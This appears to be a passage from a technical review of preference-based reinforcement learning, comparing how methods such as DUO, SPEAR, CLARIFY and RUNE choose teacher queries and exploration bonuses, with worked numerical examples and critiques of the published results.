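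A system can combine recency and disagreement by first restricting the pool to recent behaviour, then ranking what remains by disagreement. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, does this and then removes near duplicates.

Their measure of relevance is how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in a stored trajectory $\tau$ of length $T$:

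$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The method expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above the buffer's average, sets negative values to zero and samples trajectories in proportion to the result. If four trajectories score −1,200, −1,000, −800 and −600, the average is −900 and the standard deviation is about 224, so the method never draws the first two and draws the other two 25% and 75% of the time. Unlike a cutoff by age, this method can keep an old trajectory if the robot would still behave that way. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes weak results to outdated experience and samples trajectories by their likelihood under the policy.

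DUO cuts the sampled trajectories into random pairs of segments and discards every pair for which all three ensemble members predict the same preferred segment. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference. Of the four example pairs scored earlier, it would discard C and rank D (a gap of 0.96) above B (0.80). Two near-identical clips with predictions of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 would pass the first filter but rank near the bottom, because their gap is only 0.02.

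To avoid redundant queries, DUO describes each pair by the difference in predicted reward at each step, groups similar pairs with k-means and queries the pair nearest the centre of each group. It sets the number of groups automatically, so some sessions use fewer queries than planned and the query budget lasts longer.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other systems, using five runs each. DUO did best on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk and finished slightly behind QPA on Cheetah-run. It also did best on three of four arm tasks. On the fourth, Door Open, all the methods ended at about the same success rate, but DUO learned faster and needed only about 2,760 answers. Apart from its choice of queries, DUO follows PEBBLE's design, so it got these results without QPA's hybrid replay.

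Part of DUO's gain came from the timing of its queries. When Feng and colleagues spread the other systems' queries over a longer period on Quadruped-walk, all of those systems improved, though DUO stayed ahead. With a teacher that made random mistakes, QPA did slightly better than DUO.

DUO's ablation comes closest to testing disagreement within a pool of relevant candidates. Removing any one of its three filters, including the uncertainty filter, reduced performance. This suggests that disagreement is useful once the candidates are relevant to the policy. The evidence would be stronger if the test had compared disagreement with random selection on QPA's pool of ten trajectories, without clustering and with everything else the same.

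Feng and colleagues also had one person, who already knew the task, teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg, giving 150 answers for each method. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. We can't tell from one teacher and one task how large the benefit would be for other people.

### Queries that separate candidate policies

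Recent behaviour is only a rough guide to what an agent needs to know. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) instead choose queries whose answers would help identify the best policy. In their example, a robot that can make only four moves collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The two routes that could be optimal both collect a cherry, and neither reaches a pear, so asking about cherries or pears wouldn't help the robot choose between the routes.

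Their method keeps a set of candidate policies. It draws plausible reward functions from a Bayesian reward model and trains a policy on each. Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be the model's uncertain estimate of policy $\pi$'s return, $H$ the entropy and $I$ the information gain. The method first finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, then the query $q$ whose answer $y$ would reveal most about that difference:

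$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, (q, y)\big).$$

Suppose one route adds an apple and the other adds some corn. The model's standard deviation is 5 for the cherry and the pear, 2 for the apple and 1 for the corn, and its errors are independent. The difference in reward between the routes then has a variance of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. An exact rating of the cherry leaves that variance at 5, a rating of the corn reduces it to 4, and a rating of the apple reduces it to 1. The robot should therefore ask about the apple, but if it chose the most uncertain reward, it would ask about the cherry or the pear.

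Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated 20 clips. The table shows the regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the resulting policy's return.

| Selection rule | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
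| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | about 40 hours |
| Lindner and colleagues, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 | about 20 hours (Swimmer), 10 (Ant) |

Choosing queries to learn about the reward in general did no better than choosing them at random. The baselines spread their queries over the whole corridor, while the new method concentrated on the stretches that the candidate policies were using. The new method led to much better policies, though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. This supports the idea behind query-policy misalignment in a setting where the teacher gave ratings and the reward model was a Gaussian process.

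The advantage was less consistent with neural networks and comparisons. On eight standard locomotion and control tasks with 1,400 answers each, the method learned faster on average than uniform sampling. It did clearly better on Hopper, about the same on Walker2d and worse on HalfCheetah. It took about 80 GPU hours, compared with 20 for uniform sampling, because it trained three extra policies. Those policies supplied extra clips to ask about, which may explain some of the differences between tasks.

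Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, apply a similar idea to fixed datasets with an ordinary ensemble. Each reward model gets its own value function $V_i$, which estimates long-term return. The rule selects the two trajectories that maximise

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

If one member estimates the returns of two trajectories as 90 and 60 and another estimates them as 50 and 80, the score is $|40 - (-20)| = 60$. If the second member's estimates are 50 and 20, the score is 0, because they are 40 lower than the first member's on both trajectories. Disagreement about a brief stumble gets a low score unless it changes the estimated return.

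Yang and colleagues compared this rule with random and disagreement queries on seven arm tasks, using ten answers per task and the same policy training method. Scores averaged 58 with random queries, 57 with disagreement and 83 with the new rule. Most of the gain over random queries came from inserting a peg (14 to 79) and sweeping (29 to 79). These results again suggest that an ensemble's disagreement can help if it concerns the return, but training a value function for every member requires more computation.

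### What recent-only queries can miss

Queries restricted to recent behaviour correct the reward model's overestimates but can leave its underestimates in place. If the model overrates jumping, the policy will try it, the teacher will see it in a recent clip, and the teacher's answers will lower its predicted reward. If the model underrates jumping, the policy will avoid it, so no recent clip will show it. The error can then persist even if the replay buffer contains an excellent jump from early in training.

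Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB$^2$*, give an example from two-dimensional navigation. After the same four answers, QPA and their method both learned a reward that favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still stuck there, while their method had found the region with high reward. Their method trains three agents on one learned reward. The first agent only maximises this reward, while the other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest, provided their predicted return stays above 90% of the first agent's. The teacher compares clips from different agents.

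Their measurements suggest that the danger is greatest when answers are very scarce. On another navigation task, QPA averaged a return of −406 with four answers, worse than PEBBLE (−324) and the three-agent method (−211). With ten answers, it had the best average of any method, −112. In a maze, QPA did worse than PEBBLE with 8 and 12 answers but better with 16 and 20. Each average covers five runs, with standard deviations as high as 165, so the ranking of the methods at any given number of answers is uncertain. On the Control Suite with an oracle teacher, QPA and the three-agent method performed about equally.

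QPA still explores somewhat because soft actor-critic varies its actions. When Hu and colleagues removed that part of the algorithm, performance fell. An ensemble doesn't necessarily add much variety. Driss and colleagues trained several agents, each on a different member of a reward ensemble, and found that they took similar paths in navigation. On the Control Suite, this version performed much like QPA.

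A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy may also be hard to reuse. Lindner and colleagues say that their own method, designed to find a good policy in one environment, may not learn the best reward for other environments.

Some newer methods widen the pool of candidate queries without returning to the whole buffer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models fail on unfamiliar trajectories close to the current policy, where errors directly misguide its next update. They send the robot into those regions and query a mix of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. *DAPPER* (2025) pairs the current policy with one of its predecessors, so every answer compares current behaviour with an earlier alternative.

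## Pairs that a person cannot tell apart

A pair that shows the robot's current behaviour is still a poor query if its two clips are so close in quality that a person can't say which is better. Disagreement sampling tends to favour such near ties. If people guess or skip these pairs, the system wastes part of its query budget, which would help explain why random pairs often do nearly as well. The problem doesn't show up in tests with oracle teachers, because they judge a tiny difference as reliably as a large one.

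### Why near ties score highly

Suppose ensemble member $m$ estimates a gap of $\Delta_m$ between the summed rewards of two segments and predicts the preference $p_m = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta_m})$. Let $\Delta$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the members' estimates, and let $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The curve that turns gaps into probabilities has slope $P(1-P)$ at $\Delta$, so a member whose estimate differs from the mean by a small amount $x$ makes a prediction that differs from $P$ by about $P(1-P)\,x$. Squaring these differences and averaging them gives

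$$\text{Var}(p_m) \approx s^2\,[P(1-P)]^2.$$

At a gap of 0, $P$ is 0.5 and the factor multiplying $s^2$ is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. At a gap of 2, $P$ is 0.88 and the factor is $0.105^2 = 0.011$. For the same spread of estimates, the variance of $P$ is about 5.7 times as high at a tie as at a gap of 2. Three members that estimate gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.0100, while three that estimate 1.5, 2 and 2.5 have a variance of 0.0019. For 50-step segments, a gap of 2 averages only 0.04 per step.

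The approximation holds only when the spread is small. If $s$ is 10, most members predict almost 0 or almost 1 for both pairs, and the tie's variance is less than 5% larger than the other pair's. So the preference for near ties is strongest when the members roughly agree.

Information gain also favors close pairs, but less strongly. Under the same approximation it equals about $s^2 P(1-P)/2$, which is 2.4 times as large at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2. Some preference for close pairs is reasonable if the teacher's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the answer to a pair with a large gap is almost certain in advance and reveals little about the size of the gap.

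*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of the argument. It considers two segments with true returns $r_1 \ge r_2$ and assumes that each member's estimate of a segment's return is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on the true value, with the same spread $c$ for every segment. The variance of the predicted preference then rises, approximately, as $r_1 - r_2$ shrinks. The proof uses a different approximation, which makes the variance proportional to $P(1-P)$ instead of its square. For small spreads this gives a ratio of about 2.4 between the two gaps, which is too low. The ratio in the three-member example above is 5.2.

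The assumption of equal spread often fails. An ensemble is useful for choosing queries only because its spread is larger on unfamiliar clips, and a pair with a gap of 2 scores higher than a tied pair if its spread is more than 2.4 times as large. Early in training, the estimated returns may also be far from the true returns, so a pair with equal estimates may have an obvious winner.

Independence fails too when two clips look alike. A network that overrates one of them will usually overrate the other, and the errors cancel in the gap. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then

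$$s^2 = 2c^2(1-\rho).$$

If the errors on two tied clips have a correlation of 0.9, the pair has a tenth of the variance it would have with independent errors. This is less than the variance of a pair with independent errors and a gap of 2. Disagreement sampling should therefore avoid near-identical clips. The near ties it favours are more likely to be different behaviours of similar value, such as a stumble and a slow crawl.

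People make more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. Mu and colleagues labelled 60 queries at each of several reward gaps, and their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the option to skip, and labellers skipped fewer queries and made fewer errors when the gap was larger.

### When a tied answer is useful

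The best evidence against this explanation comes from B-Pref, where Lee and colleagues counted how often a scripted teacher declared ties on Quadruped with a budget of 2,000 queries. The teacher declared more ties when PEBBLE chose queries by disagreement or entropy, as the derivation predicts, but those runs earned higher returns than runs with other selection rules. Lee and colleagues suggest that the uncertain pairs were informative enough to make up for the ties.

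CLARIFY's experiments, which used recorded data, point to the same conclusion. The teacher skipped a query if the two segments' total rewards differed by less than half of an average segment's total. The table compares disagreement sampling with a baseline that has the same reward-model design but does not select queries by disagreement, and with CLARIFY, which looks for pairs that are easy to distinguish. The results are success rates for the three arm tasks and returns for Walker-walk.

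| Task | Answered: baseline | Answered: disagreement | Answered: CLARIFY | Result: baseline | Result: disagreement | Result: CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14% | 57% | 78% |
| Hammer | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Sweep Into | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23% | 61% | 68% |
| Walker-walk | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323 | 646 | 796 |

Disagreement sampling drew the fewest answers on all four tasks but still did better than the baseline. It scored 57.3% on Dial Turn and 61.0% on Sweep Into, but another table in the paper lists those same scores for the baseline with the same number of queries, so the size of the gain is doubtful.

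B-Pref's teacher had an advantage that many others lack, because it could say truthfully that two clips were equal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, add this answer to the Bradley-Terry model through a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference a person notices:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}}, \qquad P_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}}, \qquad P_{\text{equal}} = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P_0 P_1.$$

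Suppose two clips are equally good, and three equally weighted members estimate the gap between them as −3, 0 and 3. With $\delta = 1$, the probability of the answer "equal" is 0.46 under the correct member and 0.10 under each of the others. If the person answers "equal", Bayes' rule raises the correct member's weight from 33% to 70%.

A teacher who has to name a winner can only guess. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the guess leaves the correct member's weight at 33% and raises one of the wrong members to 64%. Over thousands of near ties, the guesses would average out and train the model to predict about 0.5, much as truthful ties do, but with a few hundred answers, a lot of the noise remains. Skipping does less harm than guessing because it leaves all three weights unchanged, but the query still takes up the teacher's time.

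Bıyık and colleagues tested the value of "about equal" answers with 100 simulated people in each of four environments. Learning from these answers worked better than discarding them in three environments and made very little difference in the fourth. The simplest way to handle near ties may therefore be to let people report them and to train on those reports.

### Comparing different skills

S-EPOA, Mu and colleagues' method, looks for pairs that come from clearly different behaviours. It works as follows:

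1. Before any queries, the robot practises without a task and learns a range of skills. Each skill is a distinct way of moving, which the policy reproduces when it receives a particular input $z$.
2. A small network $R(z)$ learns to predict each skill's return under the current reward model.
3. The system draws random pairs of segments, notes the skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ that produced them, and computes

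$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1 + \text{Var}(p_m)\big),$$

with the difference in returns and the variance both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

4. The teacher receives the pairs with the highest scores.

A pair with the maximum variance but no difference between skills scores $2 \times 1 = 2$. A pair with a rescaled variance of 0.6 and a difference of 0.5 ranks higher, with a score of $1.6 \times 1.5 = 2.4$. But because the formula adds 1 to each term, a pair with no variance and a difference of 1 also scores 2, even though every ensemble member agrees on the answer.

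Mu and colleagues tested the method with a teacher that answers at random if the two full trajectories have similar returns. With the threshold at 30% of the recent average return, the teacher could distinguish these shares of the chosen pairs:

| Task | Disagreement | Skill-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 33% | 48% |
| Walker-run | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped-walk | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped-run | 25% | 29% |

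If half of the random answers are right by luck, the share of correct answers rises from 66% to 74% on Cheetah-run, but only from 63% to 64% on Quadruped-run. The researchers ran their ablation on Quadruped-run. Its learning curves show that skill-based pre-training helped considerably and that skill-based selection added a further gain over disagreement. One extra correct answer per hundred seems too few to explain that gain, so contrasting skills may help for some other reason. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other systems when the teacher made no mistakes.

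The choice of teacher also favours S-EPOA, because this teacher's mistakes depend on the returns of whole trajectories, and $R(z)$ predicts something close to those returns. A person sees only the two short clips and might easily tell a stumble from a good stride, even if both come from trajectories with the same return.

### Comparing different movements

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, select pairs for robot-arm tasks by how the gripper moves, without using the ensemble's predictions. Their method first draws random pairs from the replay buffer and estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster in each segment. At each step of a segment $\sigma$, it estimates the density of the segment's positions around the gripper's current position, and $C(\sigma)$ is the sum of these densities over all the steps. The motion score of a pair is

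$$m = \frac{1}{C(\sigma^0) + C(\sigma^1)}.$$

An arm that hovers in one place has a high density and therefore a low score. The method keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, finds the main axis of movement in each segment by principal component analysis, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two axes. The teacher receives the pairs with the lowest cosines, so a pair of perpendicular movements (cosine 0) comes before a pair of parallel ones (cosine 1). This comparison can fail because the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary. Unless the code fixes the sign, two identical movements can have a cosine of −1 and look like opposites.

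Ni and colleagues combined this selection rule with an exploration bonus and tested the result on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 or 1,000 answers and five runs per method. The two changes raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86%. They raised the average from 54% to 97% for MRN, a related system that also adjusts the reward model using the accuracy of the agent's value estimates. The ablation chart shows that selection alone and exploration alone each improved on MRN in all six tasks. Selection contributed most on Door Lock, and exploration did well on Handle Press.

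The teacher was a program that compared true rewards, so these gains can't come from making queries easier to judge. Clips with more movement may show more of the task. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong on Door Lock and Handle Press, performance dropped sharply. Easier queries would therefore help if people made fewer mistakes on them, but the experiment did not test whether they do. The rule would also work poorly for a task such as standing still, where the best clips contain little motion.

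### Predicting whether the teacher will answer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, use a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, as the teacher. It compares two images of a robot arm and says which shows more progress, or abstains if it finds no clear difference. SPEAR trains a second, smaller network to predict from the images whether the teacher will answer. If that network gives pair $q$ a probability $D(q)$ of a usable answer and the pair's information gain is $I(q)$, the score is

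$$D(q) \times I(q).$$

When the system discards abstentions, this product is the query's expected information gain. Pairs B and D from the earlier example have information gains of 0.245 and 0.543. If the teacher would answer B 90% of the time and D only 30% of the time, their scores are 0.22 and 0.16, so B is the better query. A pair that the teacher can't judge scores zero, however uncertain the ensemble is. The system then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs, and the predictor learns from each new answer or abstention.

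On Drawer Open, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries, while a system with random queries needed 1,640. The teacher abstained on 30% of SPEAR's queries and 56% of the random ones, leaving 676 and 729 usable answers. SPEAR therefore needed 41% fewer queries but only 7% fewer answers, so nearly all of the reduction in queries came from avoiding abstentions.

The ablation on the same task separates the two parts of the score. Wu and colleagues call the version without the predictor "entropy-only" but say it is the same as the standard information-gain score.

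| Selection rule | Success halfway through training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Information gain only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Chance of an answer only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Product of the two | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Given the standard deviations and five runs per rule, the final gap between 21.0% and 69.7% is too large to be explained by random variation, but the gap between 69.7% and 80.7% could be. Halfway through training, the rule that uses the product leads the rule that uses only the chance of an answer by 36.5 points, which is more than its final lead.

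To save computation, Wu and colleagues ran this ablation with a program that imitates five vision-language models. The program abstains more often and makes more mistakes as the two segments' true returns get closer. The ablation therefore shows how harmful near ties are when the teacher rarely answers them and often gets them wrong, and people may not behave this way.

The real models did very poorly on close pairs. When two images were one to five frames apart in a recording, the models abstained 76% of the time, and 62% of the answers they gave were right. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they abstained 28% of the time and their answers were almost always right.

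The formula also works for people who can skip queries, and a system could train the predictor on their skips. The numbers don't apply to people, though, because a person sees a clip a second or two long and can judge motion that a single image doesn't show, while SPEAR's predictor relies on features from the vision-language model's own image encoder. The prompt also told the model to be conservative, which encourages abstention. If people can report ties, the formula needs another change, because giving ties no value would discard a kind of answer that was useful in B-Pref.

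Avoiding hard pairs too strictly can reduce performance. CLARIFY learns a map of segments in which easily distinguished ones lie far apart. It uses distances on this map to favour clear pairs, then ranks the remaining candidates by disagreement. When Mu and colleagues had it select only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on Dial Turn and from 68.0% to 48.6% on Sweep Into. They think the chosen queries were too similar to one another.

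### Measurements with people

Few studies have compared how well people answer queries chosen by different rules. The most direct figures for disagreement sampling come from CLARIFY's test on Walker-walk, which used three runs of 100 queries per method. People answered 53% of the queries chosen by disagreement, and 67% of their answers agreed with the true reward. For CLARIFY's queries, the figures were 63% and 87%. If the agreement rates cover only answered queries, 100 queries gave about 36 correct and 18 wrong answers with disagreement, compared with 55 correct and 8 wrong with CLARIFY. The policies' average returns were 266 with disagreement and 421 with CLARIFY.

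These differences are large, but the labellers were the researchers themselves. Mu and colleagues also did the labelling in S-EPOA's human test. They gave 20 answers in each of three runs per method and found the pairs in S-EPOA's queries easier to tell apart than those from three other systems. Neither test included uniform sampling from the same pool, so they don't show whether disagreement sampling picks pairs that are harder for people to tell apart than randomly selected pairs.

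Bıyık and colleagues ran a better-controlled study with outside participants, 15 for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, without knowing that volume removal had chosen half and information gain the other half. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also said more often that they could not tell the options apart in the volume-removal questions, and this difference was statistically significant on the two simulated tasks.

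That result supports subtracting the teacher's expected randomness from the score, but it is weaker evidence about deep ensembles. The rewards were weighted sums of a few known features, and volume removal, unlike disagreement sampling, favours ties even when every plausible reward function scores the clips equally. The study also didn't include random questions as a baseline. In simulations, information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection.

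Data on response times are even scarcer. *FARPLS* (2024) recorded labelling time and consistency as participants compared 115 pairs of robot trajectories, but its groups differed in labelling interface, so it doesn't compare selection rules. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether explaining the purpose of a query makes it easier to answer, using participants' ratings and the quality of the learned reward. A study could measure how much near ties hinder people by giving them a mixture of random and disagreement-based queries from the same buffer, without saying which is which, and recording their errors, skips and response times.

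## Exploration bonuses from disagreement about reward

Every rule for choosing queries picks from behaviour the robot has already produced. Suppose a robot arm has to open a door. If one stored segment in 1,000 shows the gripper touching the handle, a pool of 1,400 random pairs has about a 94% chance of including one, and a good rule may select it. No rule can select such a segment if the gripper has never touched the handle. The teacher can still say which segments bring the gripper closer to the door, but no answer will teach the reward model how much reward an open door should get.

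Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that visits little of its environment learns little about it and makes worse decisions. In preference-based reinforcement learning, limited exploration also reduces the variety of the clips used in queries, because they come from the same experience that trains the policy. Hu and colleagues therefore treat exploring states and exploring queries separately. Their method restricts queries to recent behaviour but still relies on soft actor-critic to vary the robot's actions.

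PEBBLE gets new behaviour from this variation and from its pre-training phase, neither of which uses the teacher's answers to direct exploration. The benefits of pre-training can also be lost. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained Walker and Quadruped with a teacher who was wrong 30% of the time, and performance dropped sharply when the robots switched from pre-training to the learned reward. At that point PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the network that estimates returns, and a reward model trained on bad answers then steers the policy towards the wrong behaviour. *RIME* therefore trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the reward for variety, so the robot still earns that reward when it starts the task, until the teacher's answers change the model.

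### How RUNE works

RUNE, the method Liang and colleagues built on PEBBLE, uses the reward ensemble itself to direct exploration. At each step the robot earns the mean of the networks' predicted rewards plus a bonus proportional to their standard deviation:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

The weight $\beta_t$ starts at $\beta_0 = 0.05$ and shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ at every step.

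For the robot that has only ever crawled, the three networks might predict rewards of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 for crawling, and 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4 for standing up. The mean is higher for crawling, at 0.150 against 0.133. But the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.55, so adding the exploration bonus gives totals of 0.151 for crawling and 0.161 for standing up. Once the robot has tried standing up, clips of the attempt enter the replay buffer, and the teacher can compare them with clips of crawling. Whichever the teacher prefers, the answers should bring the three predictions closer together, which reduces the bonus.

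Each network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three outputs cannot exceed about 1.15, and the bonus cannot exceed 0.06 per step. A bonus this small can decide between behaviours with similar predicted rewards, but it rarely outweighs a clear difference.

RUNE extends PEBBLE's relabelling to the exploration bonus, so each feedback session updates both the mean and the standard deviation of the ensemble's reward predictions for every step in the replay buffer. The reward networks don't change between sessions, so RUNE can reuse the stored values until the next session.

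Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates:

| Decay rate $\rho$ | Steps to halve the weight | Weight after 10,000 steps | Weight after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.000002 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 0.018 | 0.000002 |
| 0.00001 | 69,314 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

These rates lead to different amounts of exploration. At the middle rate, the bonus for standing up falls from 0.028 to 0.010 after 10,000 steps, and crawling then earns more than standing up again, unless the teacher's answers have changed the predictions. At the fastest rate, the bonus has vanished by 10,000 steps. The robot appears to act for 10,000 steps between feedback sessions in these experiments, so the fastest rate would end exploration before a second batch of answers arrived.

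### Other exploration bonuses

Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three older bonuses, also added to PEBBLE's learned reward:

| Bonus | How the system calculates it | What makes it fall |
|---|---|---|
| State entropy | Distance from a state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of 512 stored states | More visits to similar states |
| Prediction error | Error of one network that predicts the next state | Better predictions of what actions do |
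| Dynamics disagreement | Variance among five networks that predict the next state | More experience of what actions do |
| Reward disagreement (RUNE) | Standard deviation of three reward networks | Answers about similar behaviour |

The first three bonuses reward novelty regardless of the task. A robot arm can earn them by waving in an empty corner until that corner becomes familiar. After the gripper has turned a door handle a hundred times, the networks may predict the handle's movement well, which would make the bonuses for prediction error and dynamics disagreement low. RUNE's bonus for turning the handle can still be high if the teacher has never compared clips of it.

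RUNE's bonus therefore favors states that the teacher's answers haven't covered, whether or not they are relevant to the task. For example, the reward networks may disagree about an empty corner if none of the queries has shown it.

All three older bonuses made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE sped it up the most on every task in the comparison. RUNE also needed no extra networks, while dynamics disagreement needed five. The tuning complicates the comparison, though, because every bonus started with the same weight of 0.05, even though a distance between states, a prediction error and a spread of rewards have different units. A weight that suits one bonus may be much too large or too small for another.

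### Results on robot-arm tasks

The main results compare success rates at the end of training, with and without RUNE, for two budgets of answers from an oracle teacher. The baseline is PEBBLE on the first six tasks and an on-policy system on Button Press. Success rates are percentages, given as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Task | Answers | Baseline, smaller budget | RUNE, smaller budget | Baseline, larger budget | RUNE, larger budget |
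|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 or 10,000 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 | 98 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 or 10,000 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 or 5,000 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 | 66 ± 42 | 80 ± 40 |
| Door Open | 2,000 or 4,000 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 or 1,000 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 or 1,000 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 | 94 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 |
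| Button Press | 10,000 or 20,000 | 35 ± 31 | 51 ± 27 | 46 ± 20 | 64 ± 18 |

RUNE never did worse than the baseline, PEBBLE. On all seven tasks, RUNE with half the answers did at least as well as PEBBLE with the full number. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bonus halves the number of answers needed, because doubling the number of answers hardly helped PEBBLE on some tasks. On Door Unlock, for example, it raised PEBBLE's success rate only from 64% to 66%.

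No single gap in the table is large enough to rule out chance. Five runs give a result of 80 ± 40 when four always succeed and one always fails, so the 20-point gap on Door Close may come from one failed run.

The consistency across tasks is better evidence, but tuning weakens it. If RUNE and the baseline were equally good, RUNE would win on all seven tasks with the smaller budget less than 1% of the time. But Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for RUNE and reported the best results. If they chose the rate separately for each task, using the same runs they reported, the best of three RUNE results would beat the single baseline result on a given task three times out of four by chance, and on all seven about 13% of the time.

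Liang and colleagues also reduced the number of queries per session from 50 to 10 on Window Close. PEBBLE's final success rate fell considerably, while RUNE continued to learn well. RUNE's exploration bonus may therefore matter most when there are few answers to learn from.

A further test measured whether RUNE learned a better reward function. It used the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect the best policy. If $c$ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards, the distance is

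$$\sqrt{(1-c)/2},$$

so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It ignores the constant and scale that comparisons leave undetermined. On Door Open, RUNE's reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's and approached it faster. However, Liang and colleagues measured the distance on states visited by a random policy, which seldom opens a door. The test therefore gives little information about the rewards that matter most for finishing the task.

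### How the bonus can mislead the robot

RUNE bases its exploration bonus on the spread in the networks' predicted rewards, which can be high even when the networks agree on every preference. Suppose three networks that differ only in scale predict rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for a good stride, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 for a fall, and 0 for standing still. The standard deviation is 0.2 for both the stride and the fall, so the robot earns a bonus of 0.01 for either and none for standing still. No query is needed to settle which is best, because all three networks already rank the stride first.

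Differences in the constant cause another problem. A constant bonus on every step doesn't change which behaviour is best when all episodes have the same length, but it can hide real uncertainty. If the networks' constants have a standard deviation of 0.4, and their separate disagreement about an unfamiliar behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.412.$$

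A familiar behaviour has a spread of 0.400, and the difference in spread that should attract the robot to the unfamiliar one has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.012. Liang and colleagues expect the bonus to approach zero as answers accumulate, but the familiar behaviour's spread would remain unless the system normalised each network's rewards.

The bonus can also keep attracting the robot to behaviour that no query covers. A novelty bonus falls as the robot repeats a behaviour, but disagreement about reward falls only when the teacher answers queries, and the query-selection rule may prefer other clips. After the last answer the reward networks stop changing, so the robot could receive the same bonus in the same place for the rest of training. The decaying weight prevents this, but it depends on the number of steps, regardless of what the teacher has answered. If it decays too quickly, the robot stops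 exploring while the reward is still wrong.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that any bonus added to rewards encourages return visits to a state but not a first visit, because the agent has to reach the state before it can learn that a bonus is available there. Relabelling doesn't solve this, because it applies only to steps already in the buffer.

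An alternative method adds a bonus to the estimated return of each action when the agent chooses what to do, rather than to the reward. Several networks learn to match fixed random functions of the state and action, and the bonus is the largest error among them. The errors tend to be large for actions that the agent has never tried. The networks learn from successive steps in the same way as the agent's return estimates, so the bonus also reflects uncertainty about later states. This method did better than two reward-bonus methods on several classic exploration problems, but the agent received the true reward in those problems, so the method would still need testing with a reward learned from comparisons.

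### RUNE in later experiments

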